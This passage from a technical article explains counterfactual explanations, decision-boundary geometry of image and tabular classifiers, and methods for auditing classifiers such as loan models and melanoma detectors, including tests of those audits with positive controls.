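| Fetal heart monitoring | 49% | 6% | 0% | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 1% | 0% | 0.54, 0.90 |
| Home-equity credit | 61% | 15% | 0% | 0.11, 1.71 |
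| Taiwanese credit cards | 72% | 20% | 4% | 2.65, 4.68 |

Retraining with the same seed but one fewer training example still invalidated 27% to 64% of the nearest counterfactuals. The highest invalidation rate, the 94% mentioned earlier, occurred on the seizure data, with a search method borrowed from adversarial attacks.

Moving a counterfactual further past the boundary makes it less likely to fail in a linear model, but not reliably in a neural network, where another boundary may be close by. Across the six datasets, distance explained at most 17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, and 6% or less in five of them.

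Stable Neighbor Search looks instead for a place where the network is confident and its output changes gradually. It starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for the point x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt

Here σ is the network's probability for the desired decision, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from an all-zero input to x′. The integral is the average probability along that line, which the software approximates from ten points. Seeking a high average favours an x′ whose probability is already high well before the end of the line over one whose probability jumps suddenly near the end.

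The method's experimental results are stronger than its theory. Black and colleagues prove a limit on how much the network's gradients can change when only its last layer is retrained, but this doesn't directly limit the failure rate. In the experiments, failures fell sharply even when whole networks were retrained. The counterfactuals were also farther from the original inputs, with the distance rising more than fifteenfold on the home-equity data. A stable counterfactual is therefore no longer the smallest change, and an auditor can't assume that every feature it alters was necessary.

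Retraining with different seeds can also help an auditor find the source of a fault. If a counterfactual that changes race appears for only one seed, the fault may be due to chance in that training run, but if it appears for every seed, the data or the training method is more likely the cause.

### Models built to produce misleading counterfactuals

Training can improve a model's counterfactuals, but a dishonest developer can also use it to disguise a fault. The second loan model, s = 0.10 × income + 0.20 × debt − 7, wrongly rewards debt. Its developer could use just three ReLUs to add a narrow spike that raises the score by up to 2 for debts between 14.4 and 14.6. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15 would still score −1, but with a debt of 14.5 the score would be 3 + 2.9 − 7 + 2 = 0.9.

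The nearest counterfactual now cuts the debt by about £500. It is valid, minimal, sparse and plausible, and it sounds like sensible advice from a sound model. Few applicants have debts in such a narrow range, so the spike would hardly affect the model's accuracy. Outside the spike, the model still treats less debt as worse, so a debt of 14 scores −1.2 and a debt of 10 scores −2. One spike misleads only people whose debts are close to it, so the developer would need several to hide the fault from everyone.

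Researchers have already trained models to have particular counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a method by Ross and colleagues that makes a model susceptible to small changes towards the favourable decision, so that rejected people are very likely to have a way to reverse the rejection. Altmeyer and colleagues also have a method of their own, and they warn that model owners could misuse it by steering explanations towards features that disadvantaged people find harder to change.

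Their results also show that better counterfactuals don't guarantee a better model. On Give Me Some Credit, protecting age reduced the size of the change that counterfactuals required by 66%, but the network's sensitivity to age, measured with integrated gradients, rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may have violated the method's assumptions, that other parts of the training may have outweighed the protection, or that the baseline for the integrated gradients was unsuitable. A protected feature can also influence decisions through an unprotected proxy.

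An auditor who distrusts the developer should therefore run the model at several values of each important feature. For the disguised loan model, testing debts of 5, 10, 14 and 20 would show the score rising with debt.

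## Measuring the decision boundaries of trained networks

The disguised loan model has only two features, so an auditor can expose it by testing a few values of debt, and could plot its whole boundary on a sheet of paper. A network that classifies photographs has far too many inputs for such a plot. Even the small images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, contain 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers therefore examine flat slices of the boundary, measure how far it is from real images in many directions, and calculate how sharply it bends.

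The shape of the boundary affects what a reader can conclude from a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank customer whose counterfactual involves longer working hours. The bank's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can have a jagged boundary. Moving further in the direction of the counterfactual reverses the decision again, although the customer would naturally assume that working even more hours would also lead to approval.

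### Slices and projections

A projection flattens a cloud of points onto a plane. For example, dropping the third coordinate reduces the distance between (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 12) from 13 to 5, and puts (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) on the same spot. Each spot on the resulting map therefore represents many inputs, which the classifier may assign to different classes, so the map has no single correct boundary.

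A slice shows only the inputs that lie in a chosen plane. If x is an image, and u and v are two perpendicular directions of length 1, each point in the slice is the image

x + a·u + b·v

and its distance from x is √(a² + b²). We can run the classifier on each of these images and colour the point according to the decision. Distances on the page are then in proportion to the real ones. The drawback is that a slice leaves out everything outside its plane. If the nearest part of the boundary is elsewhere, the slice makes the image look further from a change of decision than it is.

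A projection can also make a boundary look simpler. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) studied VGG19, an image network that computes 512 features of an image before its last layer picks a class. Yao projected the features of cat and dog images onto two dimensions and found an almost straight boundary. But because the last layer is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space for any such network, however contorted it is in the space of input images.

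### Lines and planes through real images

The simplest slice is the line between two images x₁ and x₂, which consists of the blends (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) examined such lines for a network that distinguished ships from planes. Most lines crossed the decision boundary at most once, but some crossed it several times. Of the lines between correctly classified ships in the test set, 89% contained only inputs that the network classified as ships. Chains of these lines connected every ship to every other, so all of these ships lay in one connected "ship" region.

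They also drew lines between pairs of flip points. The network's output varied in complicated ways along these lines, whereas it would have stayed evenly balanced if the boundary were flat.

The measured distance to a decision boundary depends on the search method as well as the network. For one image, a standard attack that looks for the most damaging change within a distance of 0.5 returned an adversarial example 0.494 away, while the closest flip point that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found was 0.178 away. For another image, the closest flip point they found was 2.14 away, so the same attack could not have succeeded.

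In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) examined decision regions on planes that pass through three images. The choice of plane matters because decision regions have little structure far from real images. When they shuffled the pixels of three photographs and plotted the plane through the shuffled images, the regions were large and smooth. They also proved that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels.

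They then trained each type of network several times from different random starting weights and measured how often each pair of copies made the same decision at 2,500 points in each of 500 planes.

| Network | Agreement between training runs | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 84% | 95% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 81% | 93% |
| Vision transformer | 75% | 75% |
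| MLP-Mixer | 67% | 82% |

Two ResNet-18s that are both 95% accurate therefore disagree on about one point in six. Many of these points are blends of images, such as a frog and an aeroplane, and a person couldn't say which label is right, so the disagreement isn't in itself a fault. But a counterfactual search often has to pass through such regions, which may help explain why Black and colleagues found that so many counterfactuals failed after retraining.

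Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had similar slices, while those of transformers and MLP-Mixers were visibly different. Wider convolutional networks had more consistent boundaries between runs. Boundaries were least reproducible in networks with just enough capacity to memorise their training data. When a fifth of the training labels were deliberately wrong, these networks' slices broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run, whereas the slices of much narrower and much wider networks were smooth. A strange counterfactual that an auditor finds in such a network may therefore be due to chance in training.

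Somepalli and colleagues also trained networks to imitate others. In almost every combination, the imitation's boundaries were closer to the original's than were those of a network trained in the ordinary way from the same starting weights. This gives some support to counterfactual methods that search on an imitation, such as SCE, provided they check the result on the original.

### Exact slices

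Testing a slice point by point can miss narrow features, such as the spike in the disguised loan model. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid this for networks that consist of linear pieces, such as those made of ReLUs. Their software works through a slice layer by layer:

1. Choose a polygon in the slice.
2. Find the straight line along which each unit in the first layer switches on or off, and cut the polygon along these lines.
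3. Within each piece, the first layer is now linear, so the units in the second layer also switch along straight lines. Cut each piece again.
4. Continue to the last layer, then draw the line in each piece where the two classes tie.

PICE, the search for provably nearest counterfactuals, has to process the linear pieces in the whole input space, which is practical only for small networks. SplineCam processes only the pieces that cross the slice, which let it find 1,000 pieces of a network with 138 million weights in about seven minutes. However, it can't show that a counterfactual is the nearest, since a nearer one may lie outside the slice.

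The number of weights is a poor guide to how finely a network divides its inputs. A convolutional network with 39,780 weights divided a slice through images of handwritten digits into 8,814 pieces, while a fully connected network with 44,860 weights divided the same slice into 318.

SplineCam can also produce images that lie exactly on the decision boundary. For a clothing classifier, images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both, as one would expect. For a digit classifier, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s. The geometry alone would not have shown that the clothing boundary was sensible and the digit boundary was not. However, these images are all blends of the three that define the slice, so a boundary that is sensible there could still be bad in another direction.

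### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, set out to measure how many different ways there are to cross the boundary close to a real image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all classified correctly by the networks. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.
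2. Find the smallest such change that is at right angles to the first.
3. Keep going, with each change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Mix these changes at random to get 100 new directions, and search along each one for the boundary.

To find each change δ, the software minimises

1/L + κ‖δ‖

among changes that cause a misclassification and keep every pixel within its valid range. L is the network's loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, and κ sets how much length counts.

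In the loan model, the smallest change that alters the decision raises income by 2 and cuts debt by 4. A change at right angles to this one raises income by 2 and debt by 1, which adds 0.2 to the score and subtracts 0.2, so the decision stays the same however far we go in that direction. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image, so the search would find at most nine directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image before ending their search.

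The table compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained conventionally and one adversarially. It gives each copy's accuracy after changes of various lengths along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Conventional, 1st direction | Conventional, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
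| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, alters each one by about one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A change this small was enough to make the conventional network misclassify nearly all the images, and the tenth-best direction was almost as effective as the best.

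The boundary was also close in the directions between these 50. As Paiton and colleagues randomly mixed more of the changes, the average distance to the boundary rose smoothly, at a decreasing rate. They conclude that adversarial examples occupy large, continuous regions around ordinary images, which contradicts earlier suggestions that they are isolated points or result from sharp spikes in the boundary.

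These averages leave out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. For the conventional network, they could cover as few as 40% of the directions. The omitted crossings are likely to be the more distant ones, so the boundary is probably further away in a typical direction than the averages indicate. The distances along the 50 original changes don't have this problem, because the search kept those changes within the valid range.

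Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away. Architecture and accuracy had less effect. Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, and found distances similar to ResNet-50's when both were conventionally trained. When both were adversarially trained, the larger network's boundary was further away, but this difference was still much smaller than the difference between training methods.

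This result is compatible with the differences between architectures that Somepalli and colleagues found, because two networks can have equally close boundaries with different classes behind them. Somepalli and colleagues compared which class a network assigns to each part of a slice, while Paiton and colleagues measured how far away the boundary is. Paiton and colleagues also compared only two architectures, both versions of ResNet, so their result doesn't show that a transformer would have similar distances.

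### How sharply the boundary bends

A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r, so a tight bend has a high curvature and a straight line has a curvature of 0. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, and it can bend by a different amount in each. A list of principal curvatures summarises this bending, with positive values for directions in which the surface bends one way and negative values for directions in which it bends the other.

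Paiton and colleagues calculated the curvatures of the decision boundary at points near 50 images. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary bent much more in the directions of the smallest changes that alter the classification than in random directions, and it bent more near adversarial examples than between pairs of real images. Adversarial training flattened it in both places. A linear explanation such as LIME's should therefore be more reliable for an adversarially trained network, although this study did not test any explanations.

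The calculation requires a smooth boundary, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, which produce boundaries made of flat pieces joined at corners. They also checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known, and report that two earlier formulas gave wrong values. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, whose curvature is 0.1, one earlier formula was off by about 150,000 on average. The other was off by 0.01, which is what we would expect if it gave nine correct values and one unnecessary zero.

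### Equally accurate models with different counterfactuals

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) tested whether equally accurate models have similar counterfactuals. They used large pretrained networks called encoders, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers (an embedding). They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier, or head, on its embeddings. They then searched from an example's embedding towards the second most likely class, and counted the search as a success if the decision changed within a fixed distance and number of steps.

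The table compares the two encoders with the closest accuracy for each type of data. Gemou and colleagues also retrained only the head from different starting weights. The last column shows the largest spread in success this produced for any one encoder, with the spread in accuracy in brackets. All figures are in percentage points.

| Data | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Success gap | Spread after retraining the head |
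|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 53 | 13 (0) |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 | 33 (0) |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 65 | 26 (3) |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 27 | 36 (14) |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 | 59 (2) |

Gemou and colleagues also checked whether the changed embeddings ended up near real data. They measured each one's distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the target class, and called a change of decision "supported" if enough such examples were close by. Models with more successful searches generally had more supported changes too. On chest X-rays, where the differences between healthy and diseased lungs are subtle, fewer searches changed the decision and fewer ended near real examples. An embedding's distance from the boundary predicted success much better than the model's accuracy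 did, and adding the embedding's distance from the target class improved the prediction further.

The gaps between encoders are hard to interpret because all the encoders shared one distance limit for each type of data. Two encoders can produce embeddings on different scales, so the same limit may be loose for one and strict for the other. Retraining the head avoids this problem, but the length of each search step depends on the size of the head's weights. Halving all the weights and constants in a head would leave the decision boundary unchanged, but the search would need twice as many steps and might run out of them. Gemou and colleagues found that allowing more steps left the ranking of models much the same, while changing the step size or the distance limit altered it more. It seems safe to conclude that accuracy doesn't determine how close counterfactuals are, but the size of the gaps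 seems less certain.

### Distance and intuitive behaviour

These measurements show how sensitive a model is. To judge whether the model behaves intuitively, a person also has to look at the changed image and decide whether the change should matter.

Paiton and colleagues give two examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-50. After a change of length 1.12 to an image of a ship, a person might at first glance mistake the ship for a car. After a slightly larger change, of length 1.2, a horse was still clearly recognizable. The network changed its decision both times. This is understandable for the ship but a fault for the horse, so no single distance separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

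The changes that made the adversarially trained network classify boats as cars added wheel-like shapes to several of the images. The changes that fooled the conventional network were mostly too faint to see, even along the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training therefore seems to make some decisions depend on features that people recognise. But it also increased the variety of wrong classes close to each image for eight of the ten classes (six of ten in the larger network), which Paiton and colleagues interpret as a weaker link between closeness and meaning. If the nearest wrong class to an image of a cat is as likely to be truck as dog, the network may be harder to fool but still not group classes as a person would.

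A distant boundary can also be a sign of a fault. The third loan model ignores debt, so no change in debt reaches its boundary, and measuring distance along that feature would make the model look perfectly robust.

### How far the results apply to larger systems

The methods carry over to larger systems more easily than the measured results do. Taking a slice through a classifier's inputs only requires being able to run it. Efficiently finding the smallest changes that alter its prediction also requires the network's gradients, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial system. SplineCam needs the weights and a piecewise linear network, which rules out standard transformers because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

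Fifty directions are 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.03% of those of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common size for larger classifiers. In the earlier example of a linear digit classifier, invisible changes added up across many pixels. If that mechanism dominates, conventionally trained networks should have boundaries at least as close in larger images. Paiton and colleagues' results for handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels, fit this pattern. Cutting the conventional digit network's accuracy to 2% took a change of length 2, eight times the length needed for CIFAR-10, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. But most pixels in these digits are almost black or almost white, which limits how they can change, so image size may not be the reason.

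The evidence on random seeds is also thin. Paiton and colleagues trained five copies of each digit network and found little variation, but they used only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network. Somepalli and colleagues trained a vision transformer with only six layers that reached 75% accuracy, so the low agreement they found between runs may not hold for large pretrained transformers. Gemou and colleagues did use large pretrained encoders, but they changed embeddings instead of images or sentences, and an altered embedding may not correspond to any input a person could inspect.

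Of these results, the effect of adversarial training on distance to the boundary is the most likely to hold for larger image classifiers, because the training directly penalises a close boundary and the effect appeared in both CIFAR-10 architectures and on digits. Researchers have also begun to map the boundaries of language models, but they need different methods because a point halfway between two sentences isn't a sentence.

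## Audits of trained classifiers and tests of those audits

An audit of a trained classifier identifies which input changes alter its decisions and judges whether those changes should matter. Distances to the decision boundary show how sensitive a network is, but they are not enough to approve or reject a model such as a lender's. An audit also needs evidence that its method would have found a fault if one existed, which auditors have rarely provided.

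### Flip-point reports on individuals

In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary audited neural networks trained on three public datasets about credit and income. For each person, their software computes the closest flip point, then repeats the search while letting only one feature, or a chosen pair or group of features, change. It then reports in ordinary language which changes would leave the decision as it is, which would reverse it, and the smallest change that would reverse it. Changes that have no effect can reveal that the network neglects a relevant feature.

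Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied a network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default on their next payment. It was right about 81.8% of customers in the test data. The network predicted that a 24-year-old customer with a current bill of $3,913 would default. They found that changing the bill alone would reverse this prediction only if the bill were −$2,310,000, meaning that the bank owed her that amount. A bill of zero should have been enough, since a customer who owes nothing can't default. They explain that the training data contained no examples from which the network could have learned this. They also show that changing her education from "university" to "other" would reverse the prediction, but they don't discuss this result, which is also hard to justify.

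A second network rated borrowers as good or bad risks. It rated the first person in the data a bad risk. Changing any one of the 20 features alone could not change that rating, and only 29 of the 190 possible pairs could. The closest flip point changed five features, including the date of the person's most recent late payment, which moved from two months ago to the current month. The paper does not discuss this change, but a more recent late payment shouldn't make a borrower look safer. Undoing the change and rerunning the network, as suggested for the law-school example, would show whether it moved the output towards a good rating.

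The third network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave a 25-year-old black man with an 11th-grade education a 99.89% probability of earning less. Changing his race moved this probability by at most 0.07 percentage points, so race appeared not to matter. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then held his education fixed and looked for the closest flip point twice, once with his race unchanged and once with it changed to Asian.

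| Feature | Actual value | Closest flip point, black | Closest flip point, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 44.3 | 42.4 |

Both flip points also make him a married man working in technical support. With those details the same, he has to be nine and a half years older to reach the decision boundary if he is black. The probability barely changed because it was already close to 100%, where a substantial shift in the underlying score has little effect. When the search could also change his education, the age difference shrank to less than half a year. The comparison depends on finding the closest flip point each time, and a search can stop at a more distant one. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used several solvers, which almost always found the same point.

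### Patterns across groups

To audit a model's treatment of a group, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compute the closest flip point for every member and look for patterns in the changes, sometimes by counting them. Among people from Mexico in the income data, the closest flip point changed the sex of 40% of the women but fewer than 1% of the men. Some of those men were high earners whom the model reclassified as low earners after the change.

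This suggests that being male makes the network more likely to predict a high income. Whether that is a fault depends on what the network is for. It predicts what people earned, and 99% of these women earned $50,000 or less, so the pattern may accurately reflect unequal pay. The pattern would be much harder to defend in a model that set credit limits. In the credit-card network, by contrast, only about 0.5% of customers had a closest flip point of a different gender.

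Group analysis also showed that the credit-risk network could depend on unnecessary features. Three of the original 23 features were largely predictable from the others. In a network trained on all 23, those three had the most influence on decisions, but test accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 72.9% for a network trained without them.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested their audit by introducing a fault. They removed 70% of the customers under 35 from the credit-card training data and trained a new network. Age, previously the least influential feature, now ranked third. They then took flip points in which age had changed in the direction that suggested bias, gave them the same labels as the original customers, and added them to the training data. After retraining, age fell to 11th place and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 80.9%. The audit detected a fault they already knew about, but they tested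 only one fault and judged the repair by the same method that had guided it.

### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

An auditor of an image classifier has no list of named features to vary, but may be able to test a suspected fault by changing the physical subject instead of the picture. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes how investigators drew on patients' skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, then compared a skin-cancer system's outputs before and after. The comparison showed that the system relied partly on the ink. This method can only test for faults that someone already suspects.

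DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images to look for faults that nobody had suspected. (A journal version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

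- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

They used clinical images, taken with ordinary cameras, and dermoscopic images, taken with an instrument that magnifies the lesion and shows deeper layers of the skin.

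The audit used ten generative adversarial networks, one for each combination of classifier and kind of photograph. The generator receives a photograph and a target range for the classifier's output. It is trained to make a realistic picture that brings the output into that range and keeps enough of the original for a second pass through the generator to restore it.

DeGrave and colleagues based their method on an earlier one, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, but changed how it measures realism. The earlier method compares each generated picture with real pictures that receive a similar output from the classifier. This rewards the generator for copying anything common in such pictures, even if the classifier doesn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared generated pictures with all kinds of real ones, whatever the classifier's output.

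To test this change, they trained a classifier on photographs without dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma photograph shown to the generators. The earlier version of the method altered the dot in its counterfactuals, which could have led an auditor to conclude that the classifier relied on it. The new version did not change the dot. The result partly answers Kelly and colleagues' objection that generative methods use one black box to explain another. But the test covers only one artificial mark and doesn't show that the generator would draw every feature a classifier does use.

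### How dermatologists turned differences into verdicts

The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Comparing these versions with each other rather than with the original helps avoid mistaking changes the generator makes to every picture for changes that affect the classifier.

DeGrave and colleagues kept a photograph only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold, and if two dermatologists saw no artifacts in them. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs. The dermatologists then examined the pairs separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions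 into a standard list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could add to.

The table shows some of the differences they found, with the effect on the classifiers and the significance for a dermatologist.

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Medical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
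| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | May indicate age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate age or location on the body |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin (clinical images) | More malignant | No established significance |

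Lesion colour was the most common difference for every classifier except ModelDerm. ModelDerm's developers had never trained it on dermoscopic images, which makes this exception less surprising.

The dermatologists also judged whether such differences should matter, and they reached quite different verdicts on three misdiagnoses. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. This mistake was understandable, since the dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. ModelDerm classified a melanoma as benign, and its counterfactual suggested that a lighter lesion would have been classified as malignant, which is the reverse of how lightness should affect the diagnosis. Scanoma classified another benign lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which probably shouldn't matter.

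Some cases remained uncertain even for experts. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, so a classifier might reasonably use them to some extent. The response to darker surrounding skin is more worrying, and it was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The generator may not separate skin tone from lighting, so the images can't show which of the two caused the response. The classifiers may be directly biased if the cause was skin tone, but even if it was lighting they may be indirectly biased, because camera makers have often designed their products to reproduce light skin better than dark skin.

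Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor predictor of accuracy. Scanoma's outputs matched their judgments about which image looked malignant most often, but other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can respond to changes in an image as a dermatologist would and still be unable to diagnose difficult lesions.

Using human observers limits the audit. How often they noted a difference depended on both how visible it was and how much it affected the classifier. They could also record only what they could describe, and a classifier might rely on a texture for which dermatologists have no word.

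### Checking one finding by direct intervention

DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pink images without a generative model by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs by a fixed amount and rerunning the classifiers. DeepDerm scored pinker photographs as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested.

The intervention changed only colour, so the result is strong evidence for the effect of colour. But no existing technique could reliably add an irregular pigment network without altering other attributes. Most of the audit's findings, including the medically important ones, therefore had no independent check.

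Another way to check an audit is to run it on a positive control, a classifier trained to rely on a particular feature. A sound audit should identify that feature. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built such controls for features that dermatologists use.

### A generator with seven knobs

Rahman and colleagues' diffusion model creates images of skin lesions from seven numbers, one for each sign on a standard melanoma checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). To audit a classifier, they raise one number from 0 to 1, hold the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measure how much the classifier's melanoma score changes.

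Unlike the counterfactuals described so far, these sweeps use the diffusion model to create a new lesion instead of editing a photograph, and they measure the change in score whether or not the decision flips. Their advantage is that the auditor chooses which feature to test, so finding no change in score is also informative.

The images first needed a colour correction. Between 78% and 85% of a set of test images had average colours outside the range found in 99% of real images, because of the average colour of the random noise from which each image began. Adjusting the noise reduced the share to between 7% and 13%. Without this correction, an audit might have measured how classifiers respond to badly coloured images.

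A neural network, not a dermatologist, estimated the seven signs in each image used to train the diffusion model. The test of whether each control worked used a second labeller, trained separately on the same collection of expert-labelled photographs as the first.

Four knobs passed this check: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures. Each raised the second labeller's reading of its own sign more than any other knob did. However, a knob can pass and still change another sign more than its own. The pigmentation knob raised the reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2, so a classifier's response to that knob can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

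### A control that had learned the wrong thing

Before the first audit, Rahman and colleagues wrote a pass rule into their code. The rule covered two positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for veil, and a negative control trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. For each positive control, increasing its own sign had to produce the largest significant increase in its score in at least three of four sets of starting values. The negative control's largest response had to stay below a quarter of the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers.

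The pigmentation control passed in all four sets, but the veil control failed in all four, so the audit was not valid by its own rule.

The fault was in the control classifier. Rahman and colleagues trained it on the quarter of images with the highest veil labels and the quarter with the lowest. But only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more, so most images in the "high" group had almost no veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures and 1.12 in pigment network. A classifier could therefore separate them more easily by vascular structures than by veil. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the control's score by 4.9, and the veil knob raised it by 1.2.

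The audit may therefore have failed because it described the control correctly. Researchers who find a flaw in a control only after it gives an unwelcome result could easily be making excuses, which is why the rule had to come first and the new design needed its own test.

### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues next paired images that had the same melanoma diagnosis and differed in one sign but were similar in the other six. The groups now differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target sign and by no more than 0.16 in any other sign. For each of the four working knobs, the researchers trained three copies of one convolutional network with different random seeds, and one vision transformer, as controls.

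The audit found the target in all 16 controls. However, the first labeller had supplied both the labels for these controls and the numbers used to train the diffusion model. If it mislabelled some other pattern as blood vessels, the vascular knob and the vascular controls would both reflect that error and appear to agree.

To address this, they built new controls with labels from the second labeller. They couldn't test the regression structures sign because it yielded only 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50. For the other three signs, the audit found the target in all 12 controls.

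These totals overstate the amount of evidence. The four controls for a sign learned from the same pairs of images and differed only in their random seed or architecture, so a flaw in the pairs would affect all four. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the sign as the unit of validation. By that count, the audit succeeded for all four signs with the first labeller and all three with the second. Both labellers learned from the same photographs, so they may share some errors.

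### Concept activation vectors

Auditors can use the same controls to test other explanation methods, such as concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. To find one for blood vessels, an auditor collects images with prominent vessels and a random set of images, and records how the units in one layer respond to each image. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses, and the classifier's weights give the direction.

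Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score. Suppose a layer has two units and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). For one image, the gradient of the score is (1, −0.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. For another image, the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the sum is −0.5, so the step lowers the score.

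TCAV needs no generative model, and it describes a network's behaviour over a whole set of images. But it never changes an image, and the direction for one concept can include other concepts that often appear with it. DeGrave left TCAV out of the dermatology audit because of doubts about its validity, including doubts that a single direction represents each concept well.

Rahman and colleagues tested their own version of TCAV, the version in the Captum software library, and a linear fit. The fit predicts a classifier's score on real photographs from the second labeller's readings and the average colour.

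| Method | Controls from the first labeller | Controls from the second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Knob audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, their version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Linear fit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

TCAV missed the target in all four vision transformers but in only one of the 12 convolutional networks. The choice of layer caused part of the problem. In the last layers of the convolutional networks, only averaging and a linear step remain before the score, so the gradient is the same for every image. Each run of TCAV must then give either 0 or 1, however weak the effect. The results are therefore evidence against the versions and layers tested, and other versions might do better.

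TCAV also accepted the flawed veil control that the knob audit had rejected. Its example images of "veil" were selected with the same misleading labels used for the control, so TCAV learned the same mixture of signs and reported a match.

The linear fit did as well as the knob audit without needing generated images. Its success with the second labeller is circular, because the same readings defined those controls. The other 16 successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the linear fit can't easily separate signs that occur together, its main weakness, and matching had removed most of that overlap. The two methods disagreed on the photographs from which real melanoma classifiers learn, where the overlap remains. The linear fit ranked vascular structures as the most important sign, while the knob audit found almost no response to them. Success on the positive controls doesn't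 settle which method is right on these photographs.

### Responses from classifiers with nothing to find

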